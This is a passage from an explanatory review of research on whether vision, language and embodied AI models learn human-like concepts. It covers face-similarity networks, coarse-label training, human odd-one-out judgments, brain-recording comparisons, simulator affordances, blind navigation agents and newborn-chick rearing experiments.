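No kind of picture produced every property, and the networks did not fall into distinct groups by training set when the researchers considered all the effects together. The encoding of relative size hardly depended on the pictures. It is therefore too broad to say that changing the pictures makes a network "more human-like", since training on faces adds one human trait and can remove another.

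### Real and computer-generated faces

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) varied the training pictures and the task but used the same architecture, VGG-16, throughout. They trained all but one of the networks on faces, using either photographs or images from a computer model that controls shape, skin, pose and lighting. Some of these networks learned to identify people, and others learned to compress a picture and reconstruct it. Another learned inverse rendering, which means working out the settings that produced each artificial face. The remaining network learned to recognise ordinary objects from ImageNet.

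The researchers then asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two looked. For artificial faces seen from the front and chosen at random, all six networks predicted the human answers about equally well. The networks could have done this while relying on different features, because two faces that differ in shape usually differ in colour and texture too.

The researchers therefore also created pairs on which the networks disagreed as much as possible. The table gives the differences between networks for these pairs in Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation. The faces are again artificial and seen from the front. An increase of 0.09 in z would raise a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.38, and an increase of 0.22 would raise it to about 0.49.

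| Change in training | Held fixed | Gain in match with people (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces instead of artificial ones | Identification task | 0.09 |
| Real faces instead of artificial ones | Reconstruction task | 0.22 |
| Inverse rendering instead of identification | Artificial faces | 0.13 |
| Inverse rendering instead of reconstruction | Artificial faces | 0.25 |

Changing the task mattered about as much as changing the pictures. The last comparison is especially informative because both networks learned from the same images. Training on real photographs helped even though the test faces were artificial, perhaps because the artificial training faces lacked hair and complex lighting.

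The advantage of real photographs depended on the test images. When the researchers showed the networks artificial faces from different angles, the network trained to identify artificial people matched human judgments better than the one trained to identify real people. For realistic faces the order reversed, and the network trained to identify real people did best overall. Networks seem to do better when trained on the kind of picture used in the test, a problem that also affects the comparison with satellite images.

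Across all the tests, three networks tied for best at predicting people's answers: one trained on inverse rendering, one trained to identify real people, and one trained on ImageNet objects. The inverse-rendering network was trained without any real photographs, so a suitable task can make up for unrealistic pictures, at least for faces. None of the networks came close to predicting people's answers as well as the consistency of those answers would allow.

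### What the task and the architecture contribute

Depending on the task, training on pictures can make a network more or less like V1. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), untrained networks had a correlation of about 0.09 to 0.10 with V1. Training with labels reduced it to about 0.02 for methods that send error signals back from the output, and to about 0.06 for methods in which each layer learns from local information. The likely reason is that the untrained architecture already responds to simple patterns much as V1 does, and training replaces these responses with features useful for naming objects. In contrast, Raugel and colleagues' self-supervised networks became more like V1 as they learned. The networks in the two studies differ in architecture as well as task, so labels may not fully explain the different results.

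In the experiments by Raugel and colleagues, a network's size affected its correlation with brain activity less than training did. Among versions trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs for the same time, the smallest had 21 million parameters and an average correlation of 0.096, while the largest had 1.1 billion parameters and an average correlation of 0.107. In a still larger network, training raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.09.

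Comparisons between existing models give less consistent results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* summarises several earlier studies. In some, better image classifiers were more brain-like, up to a point. In others, neither size nor architecture improved the match with human similarity judgments, and in one, more complex models matched the brain less well. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, training method and training set size are so strongly correlated among existing models that their effects are hard to separate. An apparent advantage of transformers over convolutional networks also disappeared when the researchers considered only recent designs.

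In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions of variation in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that most networks shared also best matched the human brain. Keeping fewer than ten of these in each network hardly reduced its similarity to the brain. The details of a network's design therefore seem to matter little for this similarity, which favours Wentworth's expectation over Kulveit's. But the comparison used natural images, so the shared dimensions could come from the world or from the way people photograph it.

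More natural pictures don't give networks every human tendency. People tend to see objects that look like animals as more animal-like than networks do. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* reports that this bias was absent even from models designed to include natural image statistics, sensitivity to overall shape, language and other features of human vision. The researchers think the bias may depend on how much animal-like objects mattered to people while their visual systems were developing. Photographs don't record which objects were important to notice.

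### Which people a network resembles

The results from Namibia complicate any measure of human-likeness, because a network's score can depend on which people it is compared with. A network that always saw rectangles first in the Coffer illusion would agree with 97% of the American and British participants but with at most 4% of the Himba villagers. The notation $L(a, d, h)$, where $h$ is the group of people in the comparison, would therefore be more exact. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* notes that image collections for training machines come mostly from highly carpentered, urban environments, as do most participants in vision research. A network and its human comparison group may therefore agree partly because they share these surroundings.

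*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) included a wider range of participants. It compared more than 200 trained networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Each had to choose the picture that best matched a sample. The tasks became more abstract, with matches based first on similar meaning, then on the regularity of shapes, and then on relations between things.

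As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the monkeys moved further from those of human adults. But the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of all the human groups, including the Tsimane'. This counts against the idea that networks resemble only people who live in cities full of photographs. It also means a network can represent pictures much as people do and still choose differently when a task depends on an abstract relation. Agreement with people varied with a network's architecture, size, training method and exposure to language.

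## What human categories and language add

Two developers can train the same network on the same photographs but give it different concepts by choosing different labels. They could label a picture of a beagle "beagle", "dog", "animal" or "outdoors", and each label groups it with different pictures. Text also contains human groupings, because writers use one word for many things they consider alike.

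### How a label moves a picture

Suppose a network places four pictures on a line according to shape. A wooden chair is next to a standing dog, because both have four legs, and a beanbag chair is next to a sleeping dog. A developer then labels the pictures "chair" or "dog". The network converts a picture's position $x$ into a probability for the answer "chair":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The usual penalty in classification is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for a chair and $-\log(1-p)$ for a dog. Training moves each picture in the direction that reduces its loss:

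$$\text{chair: } x \leftarrow x + \eta(1-p), \qquad \text{dog: } x \leftarrow x - \eta p,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The beanbag starts at −1, where $p$ is 0.27, so with $\eta = 0.1$ its first step is 0.073. The wooden chair starts at 2, where $p$ is already 0.88, and moves only 0.012. Both chairs move the same way, but the beanbag moves faster, so the gap between them closes. The table shows the positions after 200 steps, and also what happens if the developer labels the same pictures by whether they show legs.

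| Picture | Before training | Labels "chair" and "dog" | Labels "legs" and "no legs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wooden chair | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| standing dog | 1 | −2.8 | 3.0 |
| beanbag | −1 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| sleeping dog | −2 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

With the labels "chair" and "dog", the beanbag's nearest neighbour changes from the sleeping dog to the wooden chair, but with the other labels it stays the sleeping dog. Only the labels differ, so the final grouping comes from the person who chose them. A real network adjusts its connections, rather than moving pictures one at a time, until it finds visual features that separate the labelled groups. Those features then also determine where new pictures go.

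### Eight broad classes against a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested the effect of labels on a large scale. They kept the ImageNet photographs, architecture and training settings fixed, and replaced the usual 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 broad ones.

Most of the new labels came from other networks. Mehta and Bonner passed 1.26 million pictures through an already trained source network and found the principal components of its representations, which are the directions along which the pictures vary most. They split the collection at the median of the first component to get two classes, then also at the median of the second to get four, and so on. If $z_{ij}$ is the position of picture $i$ on component $j$ and $m_j$ is the median, the label consists of the bits

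$$b_{ij} = \mathbf{1}[z_{ij} > m_j], \qquad j = 1, \dots, n,$$

so $n$ components give $2^n$ classes. When the source was CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, the first component separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches. The new networks started from random weights and received only the labels.

Mehta and Bonner also made three sets of labels without a source network. For the first, they applied the same splitting method to the raw pixels of small versions of the pictures. For the second, they used higher levels of WordNet, the English word database that ImageNet's categories come from. They made the third by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.

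They then used RSA to compare the networks with brain activity from eight people and two macaques. To keep chance matches from inflating the scores, they chose each network's best layer on one set of images and reported its score on another. In high-level visual cortex, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched brain activity at least as well as the network trained on 1,000. In early visual cortex, training made little difference, and an untrained network matched macaque V1 best.

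The difference was larger for human similarity judgments from the odd-one-out task. A network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched people better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of the 1,854 objects. It also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, though Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether those differences were statistically significant. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 pictures scored higher than the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. Broad classes had similar benefits in three newer architectures.

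### Whether the cause is coarseness or human labels

The different sources of labels help to separate these explanations.

| Source of the broad labels | Human labels or words behind them | Result compared with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to classify ImageNet | The 1,000 categories | Closer to human judgments with 2 to 64 classes |
| CLIP | Captions | Closer to human judgments with 2 to 64 classes |
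| DINOv3 | None | Closer to human judgments from 8 classes upwards |
| WordNet | A hierarchy of English nouns | Closer to human judgments from 10 classes upwards |
| Three distinctions chosen by hand | Category names | Closer to human judgments with 8 classes |
| Raw pixels | None | Brain match below that of an untrained network |

The effect seems to depend on where the divisions between classes fall. Useful divisions separate broad kinds of thing, such as animals and artefacts. The pixel labels mostly separated pictures by brightness and colour, and they made networks less brain-like than they were before training. Those labels were just as coarse as the useful ones, so coarseness alone can't be the cause. Human labels aren't strictly necessary, since DINOv3 learned from photographs without them and still supplied useful classes, although people chose those photographs.

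Models trained on 1,000 categories probably match people less well because the loss penalizes mistaking a beagle for a terrier as much as mistaking it for a lorry. This doesn't directly reward keeping dogs close together, whereas training with a broad class that contains both kinds of dog does.

The measure also favours broad classes. Most pairs among the 1,854 objects come from different broad categories, so a network can score well by separating animals, food and vehicles, even if it arranges the animals badly. The result for individual objects has the same weakness, because it compares each object with all the others. When Mehta and Bonner compared networks with the human brain using fitted weights instead of RSA, the eight-class networks only approached the 1,000-class level, and matching that level took 32 classes. A useful control would assign the 1,000 categories to eight groups at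 random, which would keep the labels coarse but remove their meaning.

### What people and vision networks pay attention to

Several studies use odd-one-out choices to work out which properties of objects matter most to people and to networks. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object in a set affects which properties people use to compare the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

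The usual model gives each object $i$ a list $x_i$ of weights, none of them negative, on a small number of dimensions. The probability that someone pairs $i$ with $j$ when the third object is $k$ is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose tomato has a weight of 1 on "food", milk and wine have a weight of 1 on both "food" and "drink", and table has a weight of 0 on both. The model then pairs tomato with milk 58% of the time when the third object is a table, but only 21% when it is wine. Researchers adjust the weights until the model predicts the recorded choices, then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions found in human choices, from "food-related" and "animal-related" to "red" and "long or thin".

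Mahner and colleagues applied this method to people and to a VGG-16 network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what a thing is or what it is for), or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. Human choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, while the network relied more on visual and mixed ones. Four other networks had the same bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, but still present.

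The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, and the best-matched single dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. In the network's version of the animal dimension, some animals had very low weights, while cages and mesh had high ones. This may be because photographs of animals often include cages, in which case the network's concept partly reflects where people photograph animals. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so agreement on answers can overstate agreement on concepts.

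### Training networks on human similarity judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to correct such differences by training networks on human judgments. Collecting enough new judgments would be expensive, so they first built a teacher model to imitate people. They did this by fitting an affine transformation, which can stretch, turn and shift the space of representations, to a large pretrained vision network until its odd-one-out choices resembled human ones. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, close to the limit of 66.67%.

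The researchers used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, then drew triplets in which two pictures were usually more closely related than the third. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability $p$ to each of the three possible pairs. Other networks, the "students", learned to produce similar probabilities $q$ by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}.$$

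For a dog, a fish and a lorry, the teacher might give a probability of 0.7 to the pair of animals and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two pairs. A student that gives the same pairs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.20, while one that matches the teacher exactly has a divergence of zero.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected a new set of human judgments at three levels of detail. The ranges below cover the different students.

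| What the triplet tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Networks can score above the level of human agreement because the correct answer is whichever one most people chose.

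Most networks already learned the boundaries between categories from ordinary training, but they learned much less about how categories relate to one another. One standard image classifier scored 36% on broad categories, barely above chance, and placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. We would expect this from the classification loss, which rewards a network for telling lizards from fruit but doesn't require it to place lizards closer to other animals.

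However, an affine transformation was enough to make the teacher almost as human-like as the test could measure. Such a transformation can't add information that the network lacks, so ordinary training must already have supplied most of the relevant features. The network didn't weight those features as people do, which fits the bias towards visual dimensions found by Mahner and colleagues. On this evidence, photographs and standard training tasks supply many of the features needed for human-like concepts, and human judgments determine how much each feature counts.

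The human arrangement also helped with other tasks. After the extra training, networks classified pictures better from a single labelled example per category in 32 of 40 comparisons, and they handled unusual photographs better. This suggests that human groupings reflect real regularities as well as human preferences, although people also defined the categories in those tests.

Training on human judgments can also make networks more useful for interpreting brain activity. Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, used electrical recordings from the scalp to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen. With one decoding method, adjusting CLIP to human similarity judgments raised accuracy from 29% to 43%, where chance is 0.5%. Two other alignment methods, which used different kinds of human data, did about as well as the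 original networks, perhaps because they relied on similarities that people notice only after looking for longer, while people in the recordings saw each picture for a tenth of a second.

### Object concepts learned from text

Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into named categories. Du, Fu and colleagues studied what concepts this produces in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), collecting 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and definitions of objects, and the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Both models are far less capable than current ones.

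The researchers reduced each model's choices to 66 dimensions and compared these with the human dimensions. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and frozen treats. Unlike people, neither model had specific dimensions for red or black.

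The missing colours in ChatGPT's results could come from the test, because a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. This doesn't explain Gemini's results, since Gemini was given the photographs. Gemini did have dimensions for roundness and for crowded arrangements of small things, so pictures restored part of what text had left out.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, reached a similar conclusion with about 4,442 words, including verbs and abstract nouns. They asked four models to rate each word on scales that people had already used, such as how exciting it is, how strongly it involves smell, or how much someone experiences it by moving the torso. For each model and scale, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.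 They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on emotional and other non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on movement scales. Models trained on pictures as well as text matched people better on visual scales.

Human text therefore seems to provide much of what people know about the kinds and emotional associations of things, but less of what they learn by seeing and moving, though pictures help with the visual part. Models trained on language still differ from people in some ways. On the broad-category judgments collected by Muttenthaler and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks but clearly worse than networks trained to match human similarity judgments.

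### Whether a model's answers reflect its own processing

A language model is trained on many statements about which things are alike. It might answer odd-one-out questions by reproducing these statements, even if its internal processing doesn't group things the same way. Similarly, a person could learn that experts group whales with cows rather than sharks, and repeat this without using the distinction.

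*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people and language models on the same 30 items, using lists of features and judgments about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Human concepts had a consistent structure across tasks, but those of the language models tested did not. This supports the objection for models of that period, though a model could also give inconsistent answers because it misunderstands one of the tasks.

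Du and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing the answers of two small open models with their internal activity. For the language model Llama 3.1, similarities based on answers had a correlation of 0.55 with similarities based on internal activity, and the two matched human similarities about equally well (0.51 and 0.49). For the multimodal model Qwen2-VL, the correlation between answers and activity was only 0.38, and its answers were much more human-like than its activity (0.70 against 0.42). But they measured Qwen2-VL's activity in the part that processes images, before the language part had used that part's output, so the second result is weak evidence of how the whole model organises concepts.

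Other researchers have found human-like structure inside language models without relying on the models' answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used LLaMA3-70B's internal representations to predict human similarity ratings and odd-one-out choices. The odd-one-out predictions fell short of the maximum accuracy that human disagreement allows, and the match was weaker on visual dimensions. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that models arrange concepts in much the same way as Wikidata, a large public database of facts that people maintain.

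In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined how more than 40 language models internally represent 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. When the researchers grouped the items by these representations, the groups resembled human categories. The average score at the best layer was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Older methods based on simple word co-occurrence did about as well, so much of this structure is available from the way people combine words.

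The models were much worse at typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a model could represent this by placing "robin" closer to "bird". In most of the models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.15. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 0.38. These figures come from the input layer, before the model processes the word in context. The layers that separated categories best generally did even worse.

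### Compression against detail

Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to how models and people balance compression against detail. Large categories are simple but lose differences between their members, while small ones keep these differences but need more information. For items $X$ in categories $C$, they measure the combined cost as

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2.$$

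The first term is the number of bits an item's category reveals about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's position $e_i$ and its category's centre $\bar e_c$, and $\beta$ sets this term's weight.

For example, dividing the five objects in the invented system A into furniture and animals gives a total of $0.97 + 1.03 = 2.00$ when $\beta = 1$. Moving the table into its own category lowers the total to $1.52 + 0.20 = 1.72$, because A places the table some distance from the chair and stool. The familiar category "furniture" is therefore inefficient by this measure.

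Shani and colleagues found that groups derived from the models consistently scored better than human categories. They conclude that models favour compression, while people keep richer categories that support flexible reasoning. The scores alone don't support this conclusion. The clustering method, k-means, forms groups to minimise the second term of the score for the model's own positions, whereas nobody chose human categories to fit those positions. Human categories would probably score worse even if people and models had the same preference for compression. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a real difference.

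These studies answer part of the objection, because human-like groups exist inside language models as well as in their answers. They don't show that the models use the groups. To test that, researchers have to change the models' internal activity and observe the output, as Murphy and Brostow did in the experiments that suggested a semantic readout is important.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

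Brain recordings can measure human-likeness without relying on what people or models say. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The language models could be included because the photographs had human-written captions. Models that performed better on standard tests also tended to match the brain more closely, with correlations of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. However, some of the strongest recent image classifiers match the visual cortex less well than earlier ones did.

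Shen and colleagues also followed a few models during training and found that the models' match with the brain improved before their performance did. They suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can become more capable. The order is compatible with this, but basic features could also develop early and happen to resemble those in the brain.

The high correlation for language models may partly reflect network width, because it was measured with CKA, whose chance level rises with width, and better language models are usually wider. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found the same concern in work that used fitted weights. Several studies reported that larger models matched the brain better, but when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width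 and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

Training on more human text doesn't necessarily make a model match the brain better. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved their predictions of the next word but not their match with the brain.

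## How interfaces, simulators and robots' surroundings shape learning

Unlike a network trained on photographs or text, a robot or software agent influences its own input, because what it receives next depends on what it has just done. But it can take only the actions its surroundings allow, and people have usually decided what those are. A drawer has a handle that suits human hands, and a shopping website has a "Buy" button. The available actions can favour some concepts over others, even when the training data has no captions or labels.

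### What a simulator makes worth learning

Training robots in real homes is slow, and the robots break things, so researchers often use simulators. AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms from the Allen Institute for AI, gives every object a type, such as "Fridge" or "Mug", and a list of things an agent can do with it. An agent can open the fridge, slice an apple or fill a mug, but it can't slice the mug. The simulator also tracks states such as open or closed.

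These lists affect which differences are worth learning. Let $D$ be a distinction an agent can make, $a$ an action and $R$ the reward. The value of the distinction is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid D, a]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a],$$

which is the best average reward with the distinction minus the best without it. Suppose a maroon button and a green button swap sides at random. If the agent earns 1 point for pushing the maroon one, it always succeeds if it can tell the colours apart and succeeds half the time if it can't, so $G = 0.5$. If it earns the point for pushing either button, $G = 0$. The scene is the same in both cases, but colour matters in only one of them.

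RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, reflects many choices by its designers. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 18 of its tasks, including opening a drawer, closing a jar and taking meat off a grill. Each task has a written description, a fixed test for success and between 2 and 60 variations, such as different colours or positions. A robot arm has to distinguish the top drawer from the bottom one to complete these tasks, but learning what the drawers are made of would do little to help it succeed.

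The same applies to objects' states. If a simulator counts a drawer as open once it has moved 15 cm, an agent needs to distinguish 14 cm from 16 cm but gains nothing from distinguishing 16 cm from 30 cm. Someone putting away a thick jumper would care more about the second difference.

Other simulators supply little more than geometry and physics. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, placed agents in three-dimensional copies of real houses. The agents could move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. They received no object names, and tables and walls both just blocked their way. Such an agent has no use for a concept of a table, though it may need a concept of an obstacle.

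$G$ measures how useful a distinction is for earning rewards, but a network may also learn distinctions that don't help it earn any. For example, an agent that predicts its next camera image might learn to distinguish wood from metal because they reflect light differently. To find out how much a simulator's categories matter, researchers would need to train the same agent with and without them, then compare both versions' representations with human similarity judgments.

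### Commands made for people and for agents

How well software agents perform also depends on the actions available to them. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo fix faults in real software projects. In one version it used the ordinary Linux command line, which programmers designed for themselves. In another it used commands designed for a language model. These showed 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that contained syntax errors. The model solved 18% of 300 problems with the special commands and 11% with the ordinary command line.

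Copying a human interface could even hurt the model's performance. The model solved 12% of the problems with a search command that stepped through results one at a time, as many text editors do, compared with 15.7% with no special search command. It tended to look through every result, whereas a person would probably have stopped early.

These figures measure only performance. The model's weights were the same with every interface, so the commands can't have changed the concepts it had learned. The advantage of special commands may depend on the model. In 2025, some of the same researchers released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only the ordinary command line. With newer models, it solved about 65% of a different set of problems.

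Training a model on a human interface could influence its concepts. A model that practises on screens might learn to group a menu with a toolbar because both offer a choice of actions, while one that practises with direct commands might never need either concept. Success rates can't show whether this happens, because both models could complete the same tasks.

### Maps in the memory of agents that cannot see

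Wijmans and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents with no camera or sense of touch, rewarding them for approaching and reaching a goal. The agents received the goal's position relative to their starting point and measurements of how far they had moved and turned. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95% of the time. Their efficiency score was 63%, where 100% would mean always succeeding by the shortest route.

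The agents learned to follow walls and to recognise collisions. A simple classifier could tell with 98% accuracy, from an agent's memory, whether its last action had caused a collision. It was still 96% accurate using only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in that memory. The agents had no collision sensor, so they must have learned to infer collisions from moving less than expected.

The researchers tested whether the memory also contained something like a map by copying it at the end of a journey and giving it to a second agent at the starting point. After training to use such memories, the second agent reached an efficiency of 85%. It took shortcuts instead of repeating the first agent's detours, and the memory was equally useful for the journey back. A memory from an untrained agent that had followed the same path did not help. The trained agent's memory therefore contained learned spatial information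 that another agent could use to navigate.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and real free space overlapped by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from untrained agents. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

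The corridors show that human buildings influenced the floor plans, but the influence may have come through the decoder, which had learned from the plans of many houses and could have added the second wall itself. The researchers accept that the agent's memory alone isn't enough to predict places it has never visited.

The agents probably didn't need buildings to learn maps. Hamsters and chimpanzees also take shortcuts, and the researchers suggest that maps are a natural solution to navigation. But the researchers tested only houses, and they say it is unclear whether the result would hold for a drone in a forest. Variety seems to matter, since an agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and failed completely in new houses.

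The agent's senses may also matter. Agents with a depth camera took more efficient routes, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in their memories. A decoder can fail to find a map that is there, but if these agents had none, the reason may be that an agent that can see the way ahead has less need to remember the layout. This would fit Kulveit's view that concepts depend on the learner's senses as well as its surroundings.

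### Whether world models converge

A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action, so an agent can use it to try out plans before acting. If the physics of a task determines what a good world model has to represent, world models that start from different visual features should become more alike as they learn.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze, pushing a block and manipulating a rope. Their predictors shared a six-layer design, but each received its input from a different image network that stayed fixed during training. The image networks included DINOv2, SigLIP, ResNet (a convolutional network) and MAE, which had learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare each predictor with a reference model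 based on DINOv2.

Over ten rounds of training, the predictors based on SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference in most tasks, while the one based on ResNet remained different. After one round, agreement between predictors was usually lower than agreement between the image networks, but it often rose by the tenth round, so the predictors hadn't simply inherited their similarity from the image networks. Training for up to 50 rounds did not raise agreement steadily and sometimes lowered it.

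Worse performance does not fully explain why ResNet differed. Its predictor was worse at most tasks, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 versions (72% to 74%), which were still much more like the reference. This result fits Kulveit's hypothesis better than Wentworth's, because the simulated world was the same for every predictor and the design of the image network made a lasting difference.

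The researchers also tested whether one predictor could use another's representations. They joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another and trained only small networks to connect them. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 90% of maze trials, compared with 100% for both original predictors. In a harder task, getting past a wall, it succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. When the first three layers came from the MAE predictor, success in the wall task fell to 2% or less.

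Li and colleagues divide the combined model's success rate by the product of the two original rates:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{AB}}{S_A S_B}.$$

For DINOv2 and SigLIP in the wall task, this gives $0.62/(0.90 \times 0.86) = 0.80$. The formula favors weak models, since two models that each succeed half the time would get a perfect retention of 1 even if their combination succeeded only a quarter of the time. The raw success rates are therefore easier to interpret, and they show that some predictors can use one another's representations in simple tasks. Like the earlier comparisons between models, the experiment doesn't measure human-likeness.

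### Networks and newborn chicks in the same chamber

Comparisons with people are limited because nobody can control everything a child sees. Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, which makes such control possible. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks usually become attached to the first such object they see, a process called imprinting. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. The researchers measured how long the chick stayed near each object.

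Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded images from a moving camera inside it. They trained networks on these images without labels, then tested whether a simple classifier using the networks' learned features could distinguish the two objects from new angles. Five common training methods gave average accuracies between 69% and 83%, where chance is 50%.

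Some of this came from the networks' design. Untrained convolutional networks already scored between 60% and 76%, and deeper ones scored higher. Training still greatly improved small networks, raising the accuracy of one ten-layer network from 60% to 89%. Most networks that learned by matching successive images also did better on the viewpoints that were easier for the chicks and worse on those that were harder.

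The researchers then trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of images from cameras that adults had worn during everyday activities. This comes close to a direct test of the environment effect, though it measures recognition accuracy rather than human-likeness. Seven of the 11 networks did better with the everyday images, two did better with the chamber images, and two showed no clear difference. Overall accuracy was similar, so the networks learned this task nearly as well from a bare room with one object as from ordinary human surroundings.

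The comparison has two limitations. Because the test images came from the virtual chamber, networks that had trained there had an advantage. People also built the chamber, so the experiment compares a rich human-built environment with a very simple one. It can't show what a network would learn in surroundings that nobody designed.

### What eyes and movement contribute

A network can recognise objects accurately without grouping them as people do. So Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, examined how networks grouped 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. They compared the average similarity between objects of the same shape with that between objects of the same colour. If a network gives a red cube and a blue cube a similarity of 0.8, but a red cube and a red ball only 0.3, it groups them mainly by shape.

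Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training on video from cameras worn by adults, transformers of the three largest of the four sizes grouped them by shape, as people tend to do. They also switched to shape after training on images from a virtual chick chamber with a single object. Here the researchers measured representations directly, and again the networks didn't need furnished rooms or many objects.

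The order of the images and the camera's movements mattered more. When the researchers shuffled the images from the chamber, the networks did not learn to group by shape. When the camera stayed pointed at the object or moved instantly from place to place, the networks usually became only partly sensitive to shape. Convolutional networks depended less on movement and failed only when the images were out of order, so the learner's design affected how much experience it needed.

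The training method also favoured shape. It altered the images at random, sometimes changing their colours or turning them grey, and rewarded the networks for representing the altered images similarly. In tests on the adults' video, networks trained without these two alterations grouped objects by colour. The researchers' choice of alterations had therefore strongly pushed the networks towards ignoring colour.

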